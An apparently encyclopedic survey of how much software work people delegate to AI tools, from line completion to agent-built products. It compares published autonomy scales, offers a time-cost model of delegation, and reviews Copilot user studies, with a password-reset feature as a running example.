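# Levels of human delegation in AI-assisted software creation, from line completion to AI-built products with human review

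## What it means to delegate software work to AI

In AI-assisted software creation, people hand part of the work of making a program to an AI system. A programmer might let a tool finish the line they are typing, or write a few pages describing what a product should do and have the AI build it. The level of delegation is how much of the deciding, writing and checking in a software task passes from a person to an AI. An AI can take over some of these steps while people keep the others.

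### The steps, and a password reset

*SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, the IEEE Computer Society's outline of software engineering, has separate chapters on requirements, design, construction, testing, operations and maintenance, and covers reviews under quality. In plain terms, someone decides what to build, then designs, writes, tests, reviews, releases and maintains it.

Suppose a website's owners want to add a "forgot password" link. Someone has to decide whether the reset goes out by email or text message, and what the page tells a visitor who enters an address that has no account. The second decision affects security. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit security foundation, recommends showing the same message whether or not the account exists, because otherwise a stranger can use the form to find out who has an account. Design turns these decisions into parts.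 The main part of an emailed reset is a token, a long random string in the link, which the server ties to one user, accepts once and refuses after a set time. Writing produces the page, the email, the database table and the code that connects them.

The next step is testing with a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the program and compare its behaviour with what is expected. For this feature, the suite would check that a link is refused the second time it is used, try an expired token, and compare the replies for known and unknown email addresses. In code review, a second programmer reads the change, usually as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that someone must accept before it is merged. A reviewer who knows the subject would look at how the code builds the link. An ordinary test suite could easily pass code that copies the site's address from the visitor's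 own request, which would let an attacker forge that address and send victims a link to the wrong server.

Release puts the feature on the live site, with some way of undoing it. Maintenance is everything afterwards, including changes such as allowing password resets through a second email address. GitLab, a platform where companies store and review code, made that change in May 2023. According to Help Net Security's *Critical GitLab flaw allows account takeover without user interaction* (2024), the change introduced a bug in email verification that allowed reset emails to go to unverified addresses. GitLab rated the bug's severity 10.0, the top of the scale, and fixed it in January 2024 after a report through its bug bounty programme. The bug was an escaped defect, meaning a fault that passes every check and reaches users, and it lasted about eight months.

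### Completion, chat and agents

Every tool discussed here is built on a language model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses one. Software converts the input text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software converts them back into text.

The simplest use is completion, in which the AI suggests the next words or lines of code and the programmer accepts or ignores them. The editor sends the model the code around the cursor and displays the suggestion it returns. With a chat assistant, the programmer asks a question, such as how to generate a secure token, reads the answer and copies whatever is useful. Both tools return only text, and a person still has to run the code. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) treats inline completion, conversational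 guidance and autonomous agents as separate modes of help for a similar reason.

A coding agent adds tools to a language model. The program around the model lets it read files, edit them and run commands. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, attributes the whole difference between the agent and a model alone to these tools. The program runs in a loop. It sends the model the person's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool, such as "run this command and report the output". If the model requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it to the model again.

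For the password reset, the agent might start by searching the project for the login code and reading it, then write a plan that includes a table for tokens, a page, an email, and tests. It edits the files and runs the test suite, and a test fails because the code accepts an expired token. The error message goes into the next round's input, and the agent edits the expiry check and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, which can take dozens of rounds.

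That stopping rule doesn't guarantee that the work is right. As Anthropic's *Loop engineering* puts it, the agent "hands back something it believes works". A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the program replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from the beginning can get lost. The rule about identical messages for unknown addresses could be lost this way. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a file that loads at the start of every session.

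*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a person who starts an agent must also decide what it may do without asking. Action approval is permission for an agent to do something while it works, such as run a command or read a file. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each edit and command. In its auto mode, a separate classifier blocks actions that look risky and allows the rest. Approving actions is different from reviewing code, because someone can approve many harmless commands without ever looking at the code they produced. Some actions also matter more than others, since Claude Code can undo file edits but not changes to a live database or a deployment.

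### Five working levels

The cases in later sections fall into five levels, here in rising order of delegation.

1. Completion: the person decides what to build, writes the code with the help of suggestions, runs the tests, and rebuilds by hand whatever needs replacing.
2. Advice: the person asks an AI how something works or which approach to take, and then decides, writes, tests and rebuilds alone.
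3. Writing together: the person decides and steers, person and AI both write code in the same files, the person tests with the AI's help, and either may rebuild a piece that went wrong.
4. Role reversal: the person decides what a change must do and comments, corrects and accepts, while the AI writes the code, runs the tests and does most of the rebuilding in new attempts.
5. AI-built products with human review: people decide what the product must do and review the result, while agents write, test and rebuild all of the code.

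The limiting case, beyond the fifth level, is one in which people decide what the software must do, agents write, test and rebuild it, and nobody reads the code. A software factory is a set-up where agents turn specifications into working software, and it is "dark" when nobody reads the code. A specification here means a written statement of what the software must do, detailed enough to build and test from.

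The levels don't form a strict order. A programmer who asks a chat assistant which design to use hands over some of the deciding and none of the typing, whereas one who accepts completions does the reverse. The same programmer may also work at different levels, writing the token code by hand and leaving the email template to an agent. The boundary of role reversal is especially unclear. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) divides the supervisor's job into activities such as planning, monitoring, waiting and reviewing, and adds the "manual fix", in which the developer corrects the code directly instead of sending it back to the AI. A developer who makes enough manual fixes is writing the code together with the AI again. Published scales divide the levels differently; *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), for example, starts from a level with no AI and models its steps on those for self-driving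 cars.

### When delegation saves time

Let H be the minutes a task takes by hand. Let b be the minutes spent on the brief, the instructions and context a person gives before the AI starts, and v the minutes spent checking what comes back. Let p be the probability that the result is usable. The person pays b and v every time. With probability 1 − p the result is no good, and they do the task by hand after all. So on average delegation takes

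b + v + (1 − p)H

minutes, and it saves time only if b + v is less than pH.

Suppose the password reset takes two hours by hand, so H = 120 minutes. With b = 10, v = 20 and p = 0.7, delegation takes 10 + 20 + 0.3 × 120 = 66 minutes, which saves 54 minutes. Now suppose the code is harder to check and the agent is less reliable, with v = 60 and p = 0.5. Delegation then takes 10 + 60 + 0.5 × 120 = 130 minutes, 10 minutes longer than doing the work by hand. Delegation breaks even when p = (b + v)/H, which is 25% in the first example and 58% in the second.

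The rule leaves out the AI's own working time because it assumes that the person does something else meanwhile, so making the AI faster doesn't change the result. Even with a perfect AI (p = 1), the first example still takes 30 minutes, so its speed-up can't exceed four times unless briefing or checking gets quicker. The quantities also grow with the level of delegation. For a line completion, H is the few seconds it takes to type the line, b is close to zero and v is the time for a glance. For a whole product, H may be months, so a brief that takes days to write can be well worth the time.

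A person whose first attempt fails could also try the AI again. If each attempt takes b + v minutes and succeeds with probability p, independently of the last, repeating until one succeeds takes (b + v)/p minutes on average, which is 43 minutes in the first example and 140 in the second. Retrying therefore saves more time when delegating was already worthwhile and loses more when it wasn't, and the threshold between the two is the same as before. Assuming independence is optimistic because a task the agent has failed at once is probably hard, although the person may write a better brief the second time.

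OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same calculation. It tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including software, and had experts compare the results blind with a professional's work. On the 220 tasks analysed, an expert took 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster if nobody checks its work, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. Under the rule, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That reduces the speed-up to 1.12 times, as the paper reports, or 1.39 times with unlimited retries. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, and using it slowed the work to 0.87 times the expert's speed with one try and 0.46 times with retries.

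The match with the rule above is close but not exact. Patwardhan and colleagues have no term for briefing, because every task came with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so saving time on briefing (b) can lower p. Their success rate also counts only work that beat the expert's. The most common verdict on GPT-5's losing entries was "acceptable but subpar", which suggests that the share of usable results was well above 39%. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) recomputes the figure without assuming that every losing entry needs a full redo and gets a range from 1.12 to 3.56 times.

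These success rates are also old. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, which describes the same trade-off, reports that the later GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time and estimates a saving of three hours on a seven-hour task. With the essay's one hour for checking, the rule gives a saving of about four hours before subtracting briefing time; with GDPval's 109 minutes of review, the saving is close to the essay's three. By September 2026, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) was using an adapted version of the GDPval tasks to rank GPT-6 Astra.

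### The cost of what slips through

So far the rule assumes that checking catches every fault. It doesn't, so delegation needs a further term:

b + v + (1 − p)H + ec

Here e is how many more escaped defects a delegated task produces, on average, than one done by hand, and c is the number of minutes lost to each escaped defect. The meaning of p also changes slightly, to the probability that the person accepts the result, rightly or wrongly.

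Lijo calculates a break-even point by dividing the time saved per task by e, the number of extra escaped defects per task. If the first example's 54 minutes come with three extra escaped defects per hundred tasks, delegation is worthwhile only while the average defect does less harm than losing 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours, of work. A misaligned button never does that much harm, but a password reset form that lets strangers take over accounts surely does, although most faults in such a form will be milder.

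There is a tradeoff between v and e. Someone who skims the agent's code for two minutes and accepts it improves every term that can be timed, but the loss appears later and often falls on somebody else. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this tradeoff. A worker chooses how often to delegate and how hard to check, checking catches only some errors, and the worker redoes by hand whatever it catches. In the paper's illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Unchecked delegation therefore lowers quality, but if checking caught every error, the pair would succeed 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75, or about 91%, of the time. The main result is that a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can shift a worker's best choice from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, or from checked delegation to none. Since the employer bears losses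 that the worker doesn't, a rational worker may check too little.

Lijo treats checking as a search in which a defect takes κ minutes to find on average, a known defect takes R minutes to repair, and a missed one causes a loss equivalent to c minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that threshold is about 0.85%, and an AI that is wrong 30% of the time calls for about 18 minutes of checking. Above the threshold, a better model speeds up the work, but just as many defects get through because a sensible worker responds by checking less.

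Before a team can leave code unread with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, someone must check 352 results of the same kind and find no faults. Lijo's inputs are illustrative, not measurements of real code, and a team with good automatic tests can catch faults without reading the code. But a defect like GitLab's would lose a team far more than the ten hours assumed here, so the tolerable error rate would be lower.

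## How published scales define the levels

### Scales from before coding agents

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of delegation to machines back to a ten-level scale for the remote control of underwater machines, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, with a narrower choice at level 3 and a recommendation at level 4, but the person still decides and acts. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. From level 7 upwards the computer decides and acts by itself. It always informs the person at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and does so only when its own rules call for a report at levels 9 and 10.

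The scale grades a single decision by who makes it, who carries it out and who is told about it, regardless of the decision's size. A programmer who presses Tab to accept half a line of code and one who approves a thousand-line pull request are both at level 5, because the computer has proposed one thing and it takes effect when a person approves it.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens graded machines separately on four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent that may search a live website's logs without asking, but may not change any code, rates high for gathering information and low for carrying out actions. Most software scales went back to a single number, which causes some of their disagreements.

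Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar (2018), in *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering*, adopted the ten levels in a scheme called AI-SEAL, which also records what type of AI a tool uses and where it acts: on the development process, on the product's source code, or on the software while it runs. A tool that predicts the severity of reported bugs, and that the team may ignore, acts on the process at level 2. A program that repairs bugs automatically acts on the product. Feldt and colleagues argue that risk grows with the level and with closeness to the running system, since people have less time to reverse a bad decision. They advise companies new to a technology to start at a low level and far from the running system. Of the 15 research papers they classified, 12 concerned the process and 11 were at levels 2 to 4. They concede in a footnote that for some tasks giving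 a person the last word may be riskier.

### What the driving levels grade

Most later scales take their numbering from the engineering society SAE, which sorts driving systems into levels 0 to 5. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gave the levels short names such as "partial" and "high" driving automation. In September 2026 SAE (2026) switched to plainer descriptions to make the differences easier to understand. At level 1 the car handles steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both. The driver supervises all the time at both levels. At level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, and a person must take over after an alert or an evident fault. At level 4 the conditions are still limited, but nobody has to take over to keep the risk down. At level 5 the car can drive in all conditions in which a person could.

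Melegati and Guerra (2023), in *DAnTE*, their own scale for software tools, describe SAE's taxonomy as having only one dimension, but each step up changes something different. At level 2, the car does more of the driving. At level 3, the person no longer has to supervise constantly, and at level 4, they no longer have to take over when something goes wrong. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive. Software work may not go through these changes in the same order, or one at a time.

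SAE also has two rules that many software scales leave out. The level applies to the feature that is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The level also depends on the role the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver does, so someone who stops watching the road with level 1 cruise control on is still the driver.

### Scales that grade the size of the work

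Melegati and Guerra thought the levels AI-SEAL borrowed ignored what is specific to software, so they wrote new ones. At level 1, a tool only gives information, such as underlining a syntax error in an editor, and at level 2 it suggests changes. At level 3, it writes a function or class from a short description. At level 4, it produces a complete solution that a developer must verify, and at level 5 the solution needs no verification. In 2023 they found no tool that reliably reached level 4, though ordinary coding agents now fit that level's description.

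Sourcegraph, the company behind the coding assistant Cody, set out its levels in *How we're thinking about the levels of code AI* at about the same time, and a conference talk uses them (AI Engineer, 2023). At level 1 the AI completes code, and at level 2 it writes longer blocks in one operation at a person's request. At level 3, "supervised automation", the AI takes several steps towards a goal and a person reviews only the final result. At level 4 nobody has to review it. At level 5 the AI sets its own goals. SAE's scale has no equivalent, because a level 5 car still goes wherever the passenger wants.

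*Agentic Software Engineering* grades levels by the instruction the AI receives rather than the output it produces. At each level, the AI turns a broader kind of instruction into a narrower one. At level 1, it turns what a developer is typing into the next few tokens, and at level 2, it turns a planned change, such as a description of a function, into a block of code. A level 3 agent receives a technical goal like "add a caching layer" and works out the changes. At level 4, the instruction is a standing mandate for one domain, such as keeping the payment service reliable, and the AI must come up with the goals itself. Level 5 extends this to unfamiliar domains.

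These scales all have six levels, numbered from 0 to 5, and borrow from the car industry, but their numbers don't match. Sourcegraph puts GitHub Copilot, the best-known completion tool, at level 1, *Agentic Software Engineering* puts it at level 2, and Melegati and Guerra put it at level 3. The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro puts the original Copilot at level 0 on a fourth scale. Copilot has changed, which may explain some of the spread. But Sourcegraph was describing much the same product as Melegati and Guerra, a tool that fills in a function from its name or a comment, so most of their disagreement comes from where each scale starts.

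### Scales that grade the person's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role. An operator (level 1) does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (level 2) shares the work, and can edit the agent's output and take over at any time. A consultant (level 3) gives feedback and direction while the agent leads, and may be unable to edit the work directly. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or needs a password or permission for a consequential action. An observer (level 5) can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

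Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this by describing how an agent with the same model and tools would handle the same request, for a report on generative AI's economic impact, at each level. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it. This seems right, and it means a stronger model doesn't by itself raise the level.

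The proposed test for measuring autonomy fits the idea less well. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. A person then gets gradually more involved until the agent's success rate reaches a threshold, and the amount of involvement needed determines the level. But a stronger model will usually need less help, so a developer could get a higher level by swapping in a better model, without changing when the agent consults its user.

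Shapiro's scale, from January 2026, also defines its levels by the person's job. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) lists all six. Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete", which covers the original Copilot and snippets pasted from ChatGPT. At level 1 the AI acts as a coding intern that writes unimportant pieces, and at level 2 as a junior developer paired with a person who still reads every line. At level 3 the AI writes most of the code and the person becomes a full-time reviewer. At level 4 the person works like an engineering manager, on specifications and plans, while agents do the rest. Level 5 is the dark software factory, and the software company StrongDM has built one.

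Role names can be confusing because they may describe either the person or the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role. In the older scale, level 2 is "consultant", an AI that contributes only when someone calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the same word for a person whom a largely independent agent calls on. The meaning of "agency" also varies. Feng and colleagues use it for an agent's capacity to act, which grows with its tools, while *Agentic Software Engineering* uses it for carrying out plans towards a given goal.

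### Who has to recover

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)*, specify who has to step in when the system fails, which they borrow from SAE's scheme and the other software scales mostly leave out. In Staron's summary, in *Levels of automated code development*, level 1 is inline completion and level 2 is whole functions or classes that a person must integrate and verify. At level 3 the system carries out multi-step tasks such as bug fixes within set limits, and a person is the final fallback. At level 4 the system develops whole subsystems and is responsible for the fallback, and at level 5 it does both in any domain.

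Chen and colleagues also keep SAE's rule that a level applies to a particular use. They rate a tool for a stated configuration, task and set of conditions, and won't rate a brand in general. Of 30 current configurations, they placed six at level 1, nine at level 2 and fifteen at level 3. None reached level 4, because no public configuration met the test of being responsible for its own recovery. Three independent raters classified the same records and all agreed on 28 of the 30. This is good evidence that different people can apply the definitions consistently. However, the raters worked from prepared summaries of public documentation and never ran the tools, so their agreement can't show that tools rated level 3 actually operate at that level.

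The table matches six scales to the five working levels and to the case in which nobody reads the code. The matches are approximate because the scales were not designed to line up.

| Scale | What it grades | Completion | Advice | Writing together | Role reversal | AI-built, reviewed | Code nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-SEAL, Feldt and colleagues | Who decides, acts and is told | 2–5 | 2–4 | 4–6 | 5–6 | 5–7 | 7–10 |
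| Sourcegraph | Steps taken alone, and whether a person reviews the result | 1 | none | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| *Agentic Software Engineering* | Breadth of the instruction | 1–2 | none | 2 | 3 | 3–4 | not separate |
| Shapiro, in Willison | The developer's job | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| LACG, Chen and colleagues | Size of the task, and who recovers | 1 | none | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3–4 |

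None of the scales handles advice well. Three have no level for it because they grade the code an AI produces, and the others put it near the bottom because the person still writes all the code, even though they may not make every decision.

### One bug on three scales

Suppose the logs of the password reset site show that links fail for people with a plus sign in their email address. The link contains the address, and the page reads the plus as a space, so the server finds no such account. The level of delegation depends on how the team handles the bug.

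| How the team fixes the bug | Sourcegraph | Feng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer finds the cause and asks the AI to rewrite one function | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| An agent finds the cause and writes the fix and a test; a programmer reviews them | 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| The same, but the fix goes live once the tests pass, with a programmer on call | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The system also detects a bad fix and restores the site itself | 4 | 4 or 5 | 4 |

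The reviewed fix is close to Sourcegraph's example of level 3, in which the AI traces a bug from the production logs, proposes a solution, adds tests and submits a pull request. Its level on Feng and colleagues' scale depends on the conversation between the agent and the programmer, even if the code is the same. The programmer is a consultant if the agent asks whether links already in people's inboxes must keep working and adjusts its plan to the answer, but an approver if the agent asks only for permission to merge.

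When the team stops reading the fix, the level on Sourcegraph's scale rises, because human review separates levels 3 and 4. On Chen and colleagues' scale, the level stays at 3 because a person must still repair anything the fix breaks, even at night. It rises only in the last row, when the system takes over recovery. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the level may not change in the last two rows, provided the agent still contacts a person when it gets stuck.

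Several of the scales combine two changes in one level. Sourcegraph's level 4 means both harder tasks and no review, and Chen and colleagues' level 4 means both whole subsystems and responsibility for recovery. Sourcegraph's scale has no good place for a one-line fix that nobody reads or a difficult change that three people read closely, because each meets only half of the level 4 description.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

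Driving and programming differ most in timing. A supervising driver watches the road and has seconds to react. A reviewer reads the code after the agent has finished and can take hours, but a fault the reviewer misses may show no effect for months, as GitLab's did. So in software, "fallback" covers two jobs that different people may do: rejecting a bad change before it goes live and repairing the damage afterwards.

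The limits of an automated car are also easier to specify than those of a coding AI. A robotaxi company can name the mapped streets and the weather in which its cars operate. Sourcegraph says it doesn't yet know how to specify the limits on task complexity for a level 3 coding AI, and guesses instead that such an AI could resolve about 80% of the issues in a team's tracker. Chen and colleagues improve on this by requiring anyone who assigns a level to declare the conditions, but a phrase like "well-tested web code" will always be vaguer than a map.

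Completion may not count as automation under SAE's rules. SAE leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance because they intervene only for a moment and don't do any sustained driving. By that reasoning, a tool that offers half a line and then waits belongs at level 0, where Shapiro puts it.

SAE's rule about roles also fits awkwardly. By SAE's logic, a developer who merges an agent's pull request without opening it has neglected the reviewer's role but still holds it, so the level stays the same. Shapiro's level 5, by contrast, depends on what people actually do. If a team skips the careful review that its tool's manual calls for, it can end up running something close to a dark factory, and the design-based level would be a poor guide to its risk.

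The driving levels have also been criticized. *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, a post on a blog about self-driving cars, objects to defining a car by what the human in it does. It suggests that the levels encouraged an attitude to "level 2" systems that played a small part in fatal Tesla crashes. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) covers the evolution of the SAE standard and the criticisms of it. SAE states that the document is a taxonomy and not a safety standard, so a software scale that copies its numbers doesn't gain any assurance of safety.

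### One ladder, two axes or a level for each task

Sourcegraph defines its levels as strictly sequential, so reaching one requires reaching the one before. This is plausible as a claim about technology, since an AI that can't finish a function correctly won't manage a change across ten files. *Augmenting software engineering with AI* (2024) makes the weaker claim that higher levels typically include the capabilities of lower ones.

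Dash0 (2026), a company that sells monitoring software, applies the same idea to organisations. It argues that each level produces something the next one needs, so a team that skips a level lacks the groundwork for the next. Shapiro reports a similar pattern. A post on the blog Werd I/O, also called *The Five Levels*, quotes him as saying he has watched dozens of companies move through the same five tiers. This is some evidence that the order matters, but Shapiro also defined the tiers, and companies that all started with completion because it arrived first would show the same pattern even if the order didn't matter. A programmer can also start using a coding agent today without ever having used completion.

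Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that a single scale confuses how far a person lets one agent go with how well that person coordinates many, so he gives each its own axis. On the "agency" axis, an agent at the low end suggests actions and waits, while one at the high end pursues a goal and returns with evidence. His "agency" is closer to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy than to what they call agency. On the "orchestration" axis, the low end is a single agent, and the high end is a system that turns a backlog into continuous work and calls a person only when something fails. Ten agents that each search a code base and report back would be high on orchestration and low on agency, while one agent that spends a day rewriting a program would be the reverse.

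Osmani still describes six levels, because orchestration only comes in near the top. The time a person spends on each task may explain this. In the password reset example, briefing and checking take 30 minutes, so one person can handle 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are available. Going beyond 16 requires shorter briefs, less checking or a program that does the checking, and each of these gives the agents more independence. The axes are therefore separate in principle, but a team that adds enough agents will also have to give them more independence.

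Two axes may still be too few. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, split authority into four parts: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller ones, starting new tasks, and changing who works with whom. They treat the level as a function of the situation,

autonomy level = f(task, context, collaboration pattern),

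so the same agent can have different levels on Monday and Tuesday. Their five levels then put the authorities back in a fixed order. The bottom two levels have none of the four, the next has only the first, the next has the first three and the top has all of them. Four yes-or-no authorities allow 16 combinations, and the scale has room for four. A bot that watches the logs and opens a ticket for each new error, but may not touch the code, can start tasks without being able to carry them out. It fits none of the levels, although the arrangement is perfectly sensible.

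Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, sets the level separately for each task instead of treating the levels as a progression. Yoon, who writes for the product analytics software company PostHog, bases the level on whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether mistakes are easy to undo. The level is 0 if neither is true, 1 if only mistakes are easy to undo, 2 if only the work is easy to check, and 3 if both are true.

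Level 0 is for work that is hard to check and hard to undo, such as a change to how PostHog selects the targets of its feature flags (switches that turn features on for some users). An engineer made the core change by hand and left the routine follow-up in other programming languages to agents. Making code more readable is level 1, because tests can't measure readability but a draft is easy to throw away. Level 2 covers a rewrite of the company's database query parser, whose author barely read the code because the output could be checked automatically. A fault in the parser would have affected every query, so the new version first ran alongside the live system and then took over in stages. Level 3 is for work that is easy to check and easy to undo, and Yoon finds only a few small tasks that qualify.

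Of all these schemes, Yoon's corresponds most closely to the review time and losses that delegation brings. Easy checking shortens review and lets fewer defects through, and easy undoing reduces the loss from each one. But undoing has to cover the consequences as well as the code. GitLab could patch its reset bug, but the patch couldn't undo any earlier intrusions into users' accounts.

Yoon overstates the case by writing that the right level has "nothing to do with the model". The probability of a usable result still matters. In the password reset example, delegation wasn't worth the time when that probability was below 25%, however safe the task. Yoon also suggests raising the level by having language models judge work that tests can't, which gets easier as models improve.

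Published scales also differ in what the level describes. In *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, Phoenix assigns it to the repository, where a project's code is stored, rather than to the developer or the model. Mersch, Johns and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice*, arrange six degrees of delegation along one axis but report that engineers commonly move along it within a single session, giving agents more freedom while exploring and less as a change nears completion. Their study at Siemens collected 405 survey responses over five months. Of the feedback on how well one coding agent understood large code bases, 73% was positive, compared with 59% of the feedback on how well it carried out restructuring. A team could reasonably let that agent investigate code on its own but supervise its edits.

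In practice, people may adjust the level to the task less than this suggests. The developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* differed more from one another in how much autonomy they gave agents than they varied it between activities. The survey's first draft asked about autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five roles, but pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. Only three people took part in the pilot, too few to judge the roles themselves. But they were answering questions about their own daily work, and if they struggled to distinguish a consultant from an approver, a manager comparing products probably would too.

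### What a single ladder is good for

The scale's defenders mostly want a shared vocabulary. Shapiro, quoted by Werd I/O, credits the US road-safety agency's 2013 levels with giving everyone "a common language" for where things stood and where they were heading, when the most advanced cars had only reached level 2. Even a crude scale can help a team name ways of working as different as "we read every line" and "we only review the result", and the team will then argue more usefully about which it wants.

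Sourcegraph also recommends its levels as a "BS filter" for vendors' exaggerated claims. If each level depends on the one below, a company whose completions are poor can't credibly advertise an agent that builds features unsupervised. But the filter only works if everyone uses the same scale. Otherwise, a vendor can accurately describe a Copilot-style tool as level 3 by citing Melegati and Guerra.

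Chen and colleagues' levels are a stricter filter because they depend on whether somebody accepts a duty. A buyer who hears "level 4" can ask who has to repair the damage when a change fails. According to the public documentation, the customer's own staff had to do this in all 30 configurations that Chen and colleagues classified in 2026.

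## Line completion: the GitHub Copilot experiments

Completion is the lowest of the five working levels. GitHub released its completion tool, Copilot, as a preview in June 2021 and to the public a year later. The main experiments tested versions from 2022 and 2023, so their numbers are out of date, but the basic way programmers work with the tool has changed less.

### How a completion is made

Suppose a programmer is writing the part of a password reset that refuses old links, and has paused at the blank:

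```python
def reset_password(token, new_password):
    link = find_link(token)
    if link is None or link.used:
        return "This link is not valid."
    if ____
        return "This link has expired."
    save_password(link, new_password)
```

*Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) studied a version of Copilot that sent the model only the text before the cursor. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a later model that also uses the text after it. That text helps here, because the message about an expired link shows that the blank needs a condition about time. Engineers teach a model to fill in blanks by cutting pieces out of existing code and training it to supply them. According to GitHub, general chat models do this badly, tending to repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it.

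Say this suggestion appears in grey at the cursor:

```python
link.created_at > now() + timedelta(hours=1):
```

The programmer can press Tab to accept this suggestion, edit it after accepting, or ignore it by typing something else. The suggestion contains a bug, though it looks right because it uses the correct variable and a sensible limit of one hour. The condition holds only if the link's creation time is more than an hour in the future, which never happens, so old links would work forever. The correct version has `<` and `-` in place of `>` and `+`. A test that requests a link and uses it straight away would pass with either version.

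Other faults are easier to notice. In an example from GitHub, a model wrote `dataet` for `dataset`, and the editor underlined it. A participant in Barke and colleagues' study accepted a call to `handshake()`, found that no such function existed, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()` without losing their train of thought.

### Known work and unfamiliar work

Barke and colleagues watched 20 people, 15 of them from universities, program with Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes while talking through what they were doing. They concluded that people use Copilot in two ways, "acceleration" and "exploration". In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and wants to write it faster. In exploration, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and uses Copilot to find options.

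People accelerated once they had broken a task into small pieces they understood. They checked suggestions by looking for a function name or loop they expected to see, and accepted those that matched. Someone checking this way would probably miss the faulty expiry condition. Participants liked suggestions that finished the line and disliked long ones, which forced them to stop and read. One rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Three said they had switched Copilot off before the study because it distracted them.

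Explorers worked more slowly. They wrote a comment describing what they wanted, opened a pane with up to ten alternatives and copied the parts they liked. Some took it as a good sign if the same function kept appearing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the suggestions all come from one model and can share a mistake. One participant who tried to get Copilot to do everything made the least progress on that task. Exploration delegates some decisions as well as the typing, so it is closer to the advice level than to completion, even though the tool is the same.

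### The time spent checking

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how programmers spend their time when using Copilot. They gave 21 programmers at a large company tasks of about 20 minutes, recorded the screen, and had each person watch the recording straight afterwards and label what they had been doing at every moment. Copilot showed a suggestion about every 15 seconds on average. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. Including waiting for suggestions and writing prompts, the total was about half the session. Eleven of the 21 had never used Copilot before, so regular users may well spend less time on these activities.

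Programmers did much of their checking after pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. They accepted code they hadn't properly read because they wanted to see it with the editor's syntax highlighting, or because it was the first of several lines and made no sense alone. Checking these suggestions took an average of 3 seconds before acceptance, or 15 seconds when the time spent afterwards was included. Programmers later edited 53% of them, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked first. By the cost rule, spending 15 seconds checking a line that takes 10 seconds to type is a loss.

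One participant had a correlation matrix, a table of how closely each pair of measurements moves together, and wrote a comment asking for the positions of the highest values other than 1. Copilot offered `np.amax(corr, axis=1)`, which returns the values instead of their positions. The participant turned it down, reworded the comment to ask for the two most correlated features, and accepted this:

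```python
maxcor = np.where(corr == np.amax(corr))
```

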